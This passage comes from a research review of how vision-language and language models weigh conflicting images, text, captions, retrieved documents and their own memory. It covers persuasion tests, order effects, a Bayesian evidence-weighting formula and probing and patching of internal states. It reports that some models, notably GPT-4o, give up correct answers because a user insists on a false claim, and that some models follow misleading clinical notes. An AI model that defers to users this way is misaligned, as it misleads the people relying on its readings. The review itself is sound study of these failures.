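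The closest human equivalent to the tests on models is an experiment on bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways in young children. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, gave radiologists X-rays with a history describing either bronchiolitis or a healthy child. For half of the ambiguous X-rays, the history was false. When a normal X-ray came with a history of bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more signs of the disease and were more confident about them. The researchers concluded that the history changed how the radiologists interpreted the image itself. GPT-4V Turbo similarly reinterpreted pictures to fit a colleague's suggestion. But according to Castillo and colleagues' summary, the history made no significant difference to the number of signs radiologists reported on ambiguous X-rays of children who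 did have bronchiolitis.

Clinical information can also make readers agree more without necessarily making them more accurate. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* (Zontul, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists classified pelvic X-rays from 64 patients, first without clinical information and three months later with it. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.54 to 0.82. The information may have helped them judge unclear images, but two readers who rely on the same notes also tend to make the same mistakes.

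Radiologists can limit this influence by looking at the image first. *Errors in Radiology* recommends this because clinical information can lead to false positives. *Let us talk about mistakes* gives similar advice about earlier reports, whose errors radiologists sometimes repeat, a bias known as "satisfaction of report". However, looking at the image first may make readers less accurate. In a 1994 study of children's X-rays included in Castillo and colleagues' review, readers had an accuracy score of 0.745 when they received the history before the image and 0.693 when they received it afterwards. The lower score was not significantly better than the 0.675 they scored with no history.

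None of this shows how radiologists would perform on the same tests, since neither Restrepo and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues included human readers. Babcook and colleagues used false histories only with ambiguous X-rays, where relying on the history is easiest to defend, but Lee and colleagues left out cases where the misleading finding was visually ambiguous. A radiologist should usually have been able to look at the remaining X-rays and reject the false preliminary notes, which overturned 78% of the models' correct answers.

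## What decides which source the model follows

In the medical tests, misleading text usually influenced models more than the X-ray did. Researchers have built similar conflicts using photographs, charts, documents and recordings. Models followed the text in some of these tests and the image in others, and in several, swapping the order of the two sources in the prompt changed which one they followed.

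### Blind faith in text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. With each image, they supplied text that supported the right answer, text that supported a wrong one, or an unrelated Wikipedia passage. GPT-4o wrote most of the supporting and misleading descriptions. For the web pages, where the task was to name the brand, the misleading text was page code containing another brand's name. The prompt included a warning that the text might be inaccurate.

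Their main measure is the *text preference ratio*. It covers only questions on which the model gives one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone:

text preference ratio = (answers matching the text-only answer) / (answers matching either the text-only or the image-only answer)

These are the ratios for four of the models when the text was wrong:

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures | Web pages |
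|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text", which describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B well. On photographs, this model followed wrong descriptions almost as often as correct ones (85.5% versus 86.3% of the time), and its accuracy fell from 79% without a description to 29% with a wrong one. The phrase describes Claude Sonnet poorly, since wrong descriptions did not lower its accuracy on photographs.

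The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B rarely followed the wrong description of a photograph, yet its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%. Many of its errors therefore probably matched neither the text nor its original reading of the image.

Larger models followed the text somewhat less. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Models tended to follow the text when their text-only answer was certain and their image-only answer was uncertain, and to follow the image when the reverse was true.

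### Persuasive false text

The false descriptions in that study were short and neutral. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested messages that argue for a wrong answer. From 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, they kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly, so few of the initial answers can have been lucky guesses. They then continued the conversation with a message that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in one of four styles. A single message cut average accuracy from 100% to 51.7%.

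| Model | Insistent repetition | Logical argument | Claimed expertise | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |

Most of the arguments did not change GPT-4o's answers, but simply repeating the false claim usually did. Repetition adds no evidence about the photograph, so GPT-4o was probably deferring to the user rather than checking the text against the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the opposite pattern, and the fake logical arguments misled it most. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have scored high partly because it wrote the messages.

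Three further rounds of persuasion had much less effect than the first. Some models also became confident in the wrong answer. InternVL3-8B ended with its highest level of confidence in the false option on 28.7% of the questions where it changed its answer. A reminder to examine the image carefully raised the four commercial models' average accuracy by only 4 to 9 points. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them check the image again.

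### When the sources contradict the model's memory

In most of these tests, the text states one answer and the model has to work out the other from a picture. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed this difference by presenting the same passage either as text or as a picture of the text. They first asked 13 models each factual question five times without a passage, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. Then they supplied a passage that contradicted that answer.

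On each of two question sets, nine of the 13 models followed the passage more often when it was a picture than when it was typed. Most of the differences were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's was large. Its results on one set, ConflictQA, imply that it consistently followed about 53% of the pictured passages and 21% of the typed ones. The pictures added no information, so better evidence can't explain this gap. Claude may treat a pictured passage as more authoritative than a typed one, though the study did not test that. The two LLaVA models followed typed passages more often on both sets, and GPT-4o followed pictures more often on one set and typed passages more often on the other.

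The researchers also gave the models a typed passage and a pictured one together. The two supported different answers, and both contradicted the model's memory. The table shows how often the models chose the picture on ConflictQA, among the cases in which they consistently followed one of the two passages:

| Model | Picture first, text last | Text first, picture last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% |
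| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 83% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 79% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 9% | 7% |

When the order of the sources changed, eight of the 13 models changed their overall preference on one question set, and six did on the other. Most of the open models that changed followed whichever passage came last. Someone who tested InternVL3-8B only with the picture first would conclude that it almost always follows the text.

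The way software prepares an image can matter as much as the order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B slightly preferred passages shown as images until Lee, Yoon and Kim prepared its images the way LLaVA does, with views of 336 by 336 pixels. It then preferred typed text about as strongly as the smaller LLaVA model. The change may have made the images harder to read.

### The order of the sources

Deng and colleagues had also tested order, with the opposite result. In their test, Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the image came last. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, traced the contradiction to the prompt's layout. In the Deng test, the task instructions and the warning about inaccurate text were in the same block as the description, so they moved with it.

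Li, Wang and colleagues changed only the order of the two sources, keeping the instructions at the start and the question at the end. They tested three models on photographs and three on speech recordings, with two datasets each. In all 12 combinations, models followed the photograph or recording more often when it came after the conflicting text, by between 9.8 and 28.1 percentage points. On one set of photographs, Idefics3's rate of following the photograph rose from 66.9% to 95.0%. Order made little difference when the text was unrelated to the question, so the effect depends largely on the conflict.

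They then ran both layouts with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same 807 questions, keeping the original warning. Putting the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 points when the instructions moved with the text, but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions stayed at the start. This is good evidence that the position of the instructions caused the earlier result, at least in this model.

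The cause of the order effect is still unclear. When the researchers replaced the image with a second piece of text, swapping the two had inconsistent effects, which counts against the simplest explanation, a general preference for whatever comes last. Instructing the model to prioritise the image when it conflicted with the text did not remove the effect.

### How readable each source is

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, looked for a rule that would predict the winner case by case. Their images showed coloured shapes, which they made harder to identify by shrinking or partly covering them. The conflicting text could say directly that a square was blue, or that it had the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty about each source on its own as the entropy (H) of its answer, and compared the two:

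relative uncertainty = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

All six models followed the text less often as this value rose. They differed in their *balance point*, the value at which a model is equally likely to follow either source. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it half the time. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

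The balance point separates a model's preference for one source from its ability to read the material. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL did because more of these images were easy for it. Its balance point shows a weaker preference for images than Qwen2.5-VL's.

The type of task also affects which source a model follows. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models a picture of one arithmetic problem and the text of another, then either blurred the picture or corrupted the text's characters. Five of six small open models reacted more to the corrupted text than to the blurred picture. On 229 conflicts between a chart and a written report, all six reacted more to the blurred chart. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, did the same on the charts, so the chart result is not limited to small models.

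Blur may not destroy as much information as the same level of text corruption. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for this using the models' accuracy on each damaged source alone, and the reversal remained. It also remained when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables. But the arithmetic and chart tests differ in several other ways, including how directly the text states the answer, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

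### Adding up the evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) propose a formula that could account for many of these differences. Psychologists use similar formulas to explain how people combine sight with touch or hearing.

The researchers assembled 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. They took many of the passages from Deng and colleagues. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to heavy, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the passage's words with random ones in steps of 20%, which gave 36 combinations per question.

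They scored the model's preference between the two answers in log-odds:

s = ln(probability of the text's answer / probability of the image's answer)

A positive score favours the text and a negative one favours the image. They measured it with the question alone (p_0, the prior log-odds), with the passage (s_T), with the image (s_V) and with both (s_J). Subtracting the prior gives the evidence that the model gets from each source by itself:

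e_T = s_T − p_0

e_V = s_V − p_0

The formula then predicts the score with both sources present:

s_J = b_T e_T + b_V e_V + p_0

Here b_T and b_V are the weights on the text and the image. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If a model followed the rule exactly and treated the passage and the image as independent, both weights would equal 1. Barua and colleagues let the weights differ from 1 and estimated them separately for each model and question set.

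To estimate the weights, they used only cases in which at least one source was undamaged. They then predicted the scores on new questions with both sources damaged. The table shows R², the share of the variation in scores that each rule explains, averaged over the three question sets:

| Model | Follow the more confident source | Add with both weights at 1 | Add with fitted weights | Fitted text weight ÷ image weight |
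|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

The models blend the two sources instead of picking one, so the first rival rule fails. Making the formula more flexible barely improved its fit. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence raised R² by at most 0.001, and giving the prior its own weight and adding a constant raised it by at most 0.017.

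The weights also worked for other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the passage in steadily vaguer terms, then measured the evidence again but kept the old weights. The predictions were nearly as good as those from newly fitted weights, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

The last column of the table shows that Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the image more weight than the text on every question set. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the text more weight, and the 7-billion-parameter version weighted the two almost equally. But with undamaged inputs, the evidence from the text was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from the image in all four models. The text stated its answer, while the models had to find the other answer in the image.

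### A worked example

Suppose the passage alone gives evidence of 4 for its answer and the image alone gives −2, which is evidence of 2 for the other answer. The model has no prior preference, and its weights are 0.7 for text and 1 for the image:

s_J = 0.7 × 4 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = +0.8

probability of the text's answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69

The model will probably choose the text's answer even though it gives the image more weight, because the text evidence is twice as strong. If scrambling some of the words reduces the text evidence from 4 to 2, the score becomes 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. The probability of the text's answer falls to 0.35, so the model now favours the image's answer even though the weights have not changed.

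Qwen3.5-4B's averages show the same effect. On street scenes, the text evidence was 4.77 with a weight of 0.48, and the image evidence was −1.65 with a weight of 0.71. Multiplying evidence by weight gives contributions of about 2.3 for the text and −1.2 for the image, so the text had the advantage. On documents, the contributions were about 2.4 and −2.5, which nearly cancelled out. A study that used only street scenes could report that the model favors text, and one that used only documents could report that it has no preference, although the model gives images more weight on both.

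The formula may explain Ghosh and colleagues' reversal in a similar way. Damage to a source should matter more when the model was getting strong evidence from it, and the strength of that evidence may differ between arithmetic problems and charts. Their adjustment used accuracy, which is not the same as evidence in log-odds, so it does not rule out this explanation.

Barua and colleagues tested only open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their scores compare two answers chosen in advance, but a model in normal use can give a third answer or point out the conflict. When they let the models reason before choosing between the same two answers, the choice agreed with the score in 75% to 82% of the cases where the model chose consistently. The formula explains only about 70% of the variation for Gemma3-4B.

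### Is it rational to follow the text?

The formula can also describe an ideal reasoner. In the earlier example of a thousand patients, the note was right 80% of the time and the image reader 75%. If the two diagnoses are equally common, the note contributes ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to the score and the image reader ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. When they disagree, the score favours the note by 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, which gives a probability of 0.57 that the note is right. An ideal reasoner therefore follows the note, even though it gives both sources a weight of 1.

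But e_T measures how convincing the passage is to the model, which may differ from how reliable such passages are. In the worked example, the text contributes 2.8 after weighting, as much as a source that is right 94% of the time. If passages of that kind are right only 80% of the time, the text should contribute 1.39. The score would then be 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and the model should choose the image's answer. The formula predicts the model's choice equally well whether or not its reliance on the text is justified. To find out, one has to check how often such passages are true where people use the model.

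Most of these experiments vary readability, which also differs from reliability, since a clearly written sentence may be false and a blurred photograph may be authentic. Scrambled words at least show that something is wrong with a passage, but the false notes in the medical tests were fluent, so only the image could show that they were wrong.

When a model is told to answer according to the image, following the text is a mistake no matter how reliable the text is. Li, Wang and colleagues gave the models this instruction. When the image came first, Qwen2.5-VL-3B followed the image in only 28.3% of the conflicts on one dataset, although it answered 91.5% of the same questions correctly from the image alone.

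Order effects are also hard to defend as rational in that test, because a source's position is unrelated to its accuracy. In a conversation, order can matter because a later message may be a correction. A formula with fixed weights can't produce an order effect, since a sum is the same in any order, so the weights or the evidence would have to change with position. Barua and colleagues put the image before the text in every prompt, so their good fit doesn't show that the same weights would work with the order reversed.

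Deference to an insistent user also fits the formula poorly. If GPT-4o treated each message purely as evidence about the photograph, a detailed argument should have influenced it at least as much as bare repetition. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee sensible weighting. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tested models on tasks such as judging the ratio of two lines' lengths. It found that capable models often combined evidence in a Bayesian way, but some highly accurate ones did not adopt robust strategies.

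## Where inside the network the image loses to the text

A weighted sum of the evidence can predict which source a model will follow, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network. If a model answers "yellow" about a picture of a blue banana, there are two obvious explanations. The network may never have encoded the blue, which would be a failure of *perception*, or it may have encoded the blue but been influenced more by the prior that bananas are yellow, which would be a failure of *arbitration*. A better image encoder could fix a perception failure but might do nothing for an arbitration failure.

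### Reading and changing internal states

As a model processes a prompt, each token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Part of the updating happens in *attention heads*, small components that copy information from one token to another. The last token's state after the final layer determines the next word. Researchers use three main methods to study these states:

- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts, for example, whether the picture contains a pedestrian.
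- The *logit lens* applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there.
- *Activation patching* copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. If copying states from a yellow-banana run into a blue-banana run changes the answer to "yellow", those states affect the answer.

### The blue banana, layer by layer

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, applied all three methods to VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters. They tested ten models on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, and most of those models on 727 items that reversed the usual sizes of two objects. The size results are less reliable, because agreement between the answers fell to about chance when the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger.

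The researchers used the logit lens to track the scores of the image's answer ("blue" for a blue banana) and the remembered answer ("yellow") through the network. They called the first layer at which the image's answer took a stable lead the crossover. For colour, it came on average between 36% and 71% of the way through, depending on the model. The position of the crossover did not determine whether the image's answer won. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over 60% of the way through and ended with the image's answer ahead on 96% of the items, while InternVL2-8B crossed over at 66% and did so on only 58%. In all ten models, the image's answer won more often than it lost.

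The researchers then compared the items where the image's answer won with those where it lost. They measured how much the hidden states before the crossover differed between the recoloured picture and the ordinary one. The average difference for wins was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for losses, so the models had encoded the change about equally well in both cases. In the seven smaller models, linear probes could already decode the altered colour a tenth of the way through the network, with an AUC of at least 0.86, and their confidence was almost as high on losses as on wins.

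This is good evidence that the models did not simply fail to detect the altered colour. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test more directly whether the models had encoded the colour itself or something correlated with it.

Their other main result is less informative. Across the seven smaller models, success correlated strongly with the gap between the two scores at the final layer (0.847) and only weakly with the strength of the encoding (0.198). But an item counted as a success when the image's answer had the higher final score, so a model with a larger average gap should have more successes.

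### Patching and steering

To test for cause and effect, the researchers ran each model on a recoloured picture and replaced its hidden states at a layer near the crossover with those from the ordinary picture. They did this with 100 colour items for each of nine models. The table shows how often the answer changed from the image's colour to the remembered one in five of them:

| Model | All tokens replaced | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
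|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| InternVL2-26B | 72% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84% | 84% | 0% |

Across the nine models, replacing all the tokens changed 60% to 84% of the answers. This is unsurprising, because every later layer then works from the yellow-banana run, almost as if the model had been shown the other picture. The comparison between image and text tokens is more useful, since it suggests that the colour information was still mostly in the image tokens at that layer.

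Replacing only the last token's state changed 0% to 1% of the answers. This is a common way to patch text-only models, but in a VLM the last token can probably pick up the colour again in later layers from the unpatched image tokens. The experiment also turned "blue" answers into "yellow" ones, so it does not directly explain why a model says "yellow" without any intervention.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs. They calculated the average difference between the states for recoloured and ordinary pictures, then added it to every token. A second version adjusted selected features of the states. On 293 new colour items, the best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in three models. In InternVL2-8B, steering at layer 3 raised accuracy by more than 3 points, but steering at the crossover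 layer, where the image's answer takes the lead, raised it by at most 0.3. The crossover layer may therefore be the wrong place to intervene.

InternVL2-8B scored 83.6% before steering, but the image's answer won on only 58% of items in the layer-by-layer analysis. The two tests probably scored answers differently, and some of the items on which the image's answer lost in that analysis may not have been answered wrongly.

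### Attention heads that favour one input

Unlike a prior, which comes from training, a clinical note or a caption is part of the prompt. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) studied conflicts between two supplied inputs by pairing pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat". They asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report what either the picture or the caption showed.

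InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported the picture even when asked for the caption. Qwen2.5-VL did well on most of the image datasets but tended to report the caption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yet probes could recover both the picture's label and the caption's label from the models' hidden states. In the last layers, probes could also detect almost perfectly whether the picture and caption matched. The models therefore had information about the conflict even when they answered from the wrong input.

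The two inputs differed in how strongly they shaped the hidden states. Hua and colleagues sorted the states into clusters and checked whether these matched the pictures or the captions better. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's states clustered by caption even when the question was about the picture. Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated very strongly (r = 0.94) with how much better the clusters matched the requested input than the other one. The states came from the last layer, close to the answer, so this measure is better evidence of which input prevailed than of why.

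The researchers then multiplied the output of individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL by different amounts. Some heads promoted the picture's answer regardless of the question, and others promoted the caption's. *Router heads* promoted the answer from whichever input the question was about. The table shows accuracy after the researchers amplified one head of each type tenfold. They had found the heads using Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, whereas CUB-Color contains questions about the colour of birds.

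| Amplified head | Report picture, Pascal VOC | Report picture, CIFAR-10 | Report caption, Pascal VOC | Report caption, CUB-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 44.5% | 92.3% | 73.2% |
| Picture head | 96.3% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 24.8% | 96.3% | 95.6% |

Changing a single head shifted the balance between the inputs, which is better causal evidence than a probe can give. But amplifying the picture head made the model much worse at reporting captions. Changing the router head avoided most of this damage, though it lowered accuracy on CUB-Color captions and the model was still wrong about most CIFAR-10 pictures.

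### When the image overrides the prior

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues studied the opposite mistake in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026). They showed models a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models were good at naming the colour in the picture, but they often gave that same colour when asked for the usual one.

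The researchers identified a small group of attention heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total, that had a large effect on this choice. They then switched off the heads that promoted the requested kind of answer:

| Model | Correct about the usual colour, recoloured picture | Remembered answers changed by switching off the heads | Image answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
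| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need specific heads to answer from memory. The last two columns cover only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which excludes most pictures for four of the five models. The asymmetry also depends on how the researchers searched for the heads. When they searched by changing the picture instead of the question, switching off the heads they found changed up to 40.6% of image answers.

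Patching the last token worked in this study, probably because the two runs used the same picture and differed only in the question. The last token then carried information about which answer the question called for. In the banana experiment, the question stayed the same and the picture changed, and the picture's colour could still reach the last token from the image tokens.

### Information that a model may not use

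A probe can find information that the model ignores, such as patients' sex in the chest X-ray classifiers. The logit lens needs no training, but its results can also mislead.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applied the lens to three VLMs' errors on POPE, the benchmark that asks whether an object is present. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the correct answer ranked first in at least one of the middle layers. This may not mean that the models had the answer and lost it, because the middle layers may lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. They almost always favoured "yes" at some point when a model wrongly answered "no", but hardly ever favoured "no" when it wrongly answered "yes".

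Zhang also patched middle-layer states from runs with the opposite correct answer, and almost no answers changed. He takes this to mean that the information was not driving the output. But he replaced only one token's state at a time, leaving nearly all the image tokens untouched, so the test could have missed information that later layers read from them.

Asking the model about the visual evidence avoids some of these problems. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that five VLMs were less accurate when the wording strongly suggested an answer, even on items where they had correctly answered separate questions about the visual evidence. Weakening the suggestion in the text could change the final answer while the visual cues stayed the same. This is more direct evidence of arbitration failure than a probe result, because the models could state what was in the image.

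### Internal signs of answering without the image

When a model is given an image, its hidden states might reveal whether it could have made up its answer without the image. *Mirage Probes* tested this on Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said that it could not tell or needed to see the image.

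The researchers paired rewordings of the same question that fell on opposite sides of this line. Linear probes trained on these pairs told the two kinds of response apart with 57% to 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the response scored 45% to 67%. Probes that used the difference between the model's states with and without the image reached 71% to 97%. Some of that higher accuracy is to be expected, because the labels also came from comparing the runs with and without the image, and similar responses should produce similar states.

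*Mirage Probes* proposes two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from clues in the text, or forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose radiology questions offer few textual clues. The paper presents this distinction as a hypothesis and its findings as correlational.

The labels also have a basic weakness, because a response counts as mirage-like even if the model used the image but would have guessed the same answer without it.

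### Failures before arbitration

A banana's colour covers much of the picture, but many questions depend on smaller details. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) created pairs of simulated street scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian faced. They placed the object 5 to 50 metres away and trained probes throughout six small VLMs.

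The probes detected a nearby pedestrian almost perfectly but did worse as the distance grew, and most of this loss arose in the image encoder. Even at 5 metres, they could not reliably detect which way a pedestrian was facing from the language model's states. In some models, the encoder kept enough of the spatial layout to determine the pedestrian's direction at that distance, but the language model did not turn this information into a usable form.

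The study also found cases where the final layer contained the answer and the model still got it wrong. InternVL3.5-2B did little better than chance when asked which blinker was on for a truck at 5 metres, although a probe on its last token was almost perfect. Steering along the probes' directions could remove a pedestrian from a model's description or switch the blinker from left to right. The probes had therefore found information that could affect the output, at least for these features.

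In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) found another kind of loss in three VLMs. They used scatter plots with randomly placed points, so the models had no strong prior about where each point should be. Probes could read the points' positions from the image encoders with 100% accuracy, but were less accurate in the language models, with an especially sharp drop in LLaVA-OneVision.

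Two of the models did substantially better on basic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points, when they were given the correct coordinates as text. The encoder had captured the positions, but the language model could not reliably extract them, even though no competing text overrode them. This problem is distinct from the encoder missing visual information and from text overriding it.

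### What this implies for medical images

Faint findings on an X-ray are harder to encode than a banana's colour. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect pneumothorax from the internal activations of models that answered "no" when it was present. On the set with the cleaner labels, the final-layer probes had an AUC of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT. The probes could partly detect the finding, but the signal was much weaker than for the banana's colour, and weaker than in models that did detect pneumothorax.

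The probe may have picked up some of this signal from chest drains. On another set of X-rays, the AUC for a third model, Lingshu, fell from 0.79 to 0.60 when the test included only pneumothorax patients without a drain, though that subset had just 92 cases and the set with cleaner labels gave better results.

Other medical studies place the failure at different stages. *MedProb* (2026) reports that probes recovered correct answers from a model's middle layers when its reasoning had led to wrong ones. In one case, the model correctly described a lesion's lobulated shape but based a false diagnosis on it. The probes helped most with simple visual questions, such as which organ was present. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) argues instead for a "medical perception bottleneck", in which the model starts from a poor reading of the image and bases its later reasoning on the resulting text.

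The tests with misleading notes probably involved both kinds of failure. Giving the image more weight would not have helped the weakest models much, because they could hardly read the X-rays. But the notes also led GPT-5.5 to reverse many findings it had probably identified from the image alone. Those cases look more like arbitration failures, although nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-5.5's hidden states to check.

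## Language models that set aside documents and instructions

In the banana experiments, a picture conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and text can do the same. Many chatbots use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from the documents or from what it learned in training, and the two may disagree because a document is wrong or the training data is out of date.

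To test whether a language model sets aside a document, researchers find out what the model remembers and then give it a document that contradicts that, as in the earlier test with typed and pictured passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, their model still answered "Germany". That answer is true, so it is a mistake only if the task is to report what the passage says.

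### What recent models do

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, used 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage supporting the correct answer, one supporting a false answer and one that left the question open. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the models to give the answer they believed if it contradicted their knowledge. These are the results for events that happened before the models' training data ended:

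| Model | Correct with no passage | Gave the false passage's answer | Correct with the true passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 79.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 33.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 42.7% | 92.3% |

Some of the false answers were to questions the models could not have answered anyway. But the paper's figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 gave the false answer to about 63% of the questions it had got right without a passage, and that GPT-5.1 did so for at least 26%.

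For events after the training data ended, six models gave the passage's false answer 72% to 94% of the time. This is easier to defend, because they could correctly answer at most 10% of these questions on their own and had little basis for rejecting a plausible news report. However, when the passage supported the right answer, they still failed to give it in 13% to 28% of cases. Gemini wrote the passages and graded the answers, with no human check, so some of these failures may be errors in the test.

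In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. When a model's own answer was wrong and a user or document stated the right one, the model switched to it 78% to 90% of the time on average. When the model's answer was right and the statement was wrong, the model kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Most of these models had to choose an option without reasoning first.

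### Why early models seemed stubborn

The first studies found the opposite problem. Longpre and colleagues used T5, an older language model, and kept only questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. After they swapped the answer, a version trained on Google search questions seldom gave the new answer more than half the time. A version trained on news questions went back to the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Their main measure was the *memorisation ratio*:

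memorisation ratio = (answers from memory) / (answers from memory + answers from the document)

On questions like those in training, this ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. It was also higher when the passages used in training were less relevant. A model that often receives unhelpful passages in training can reduce its error by ignoring them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) supports this explanation. Models trained with several passages per question had ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and below 8.5% on another.

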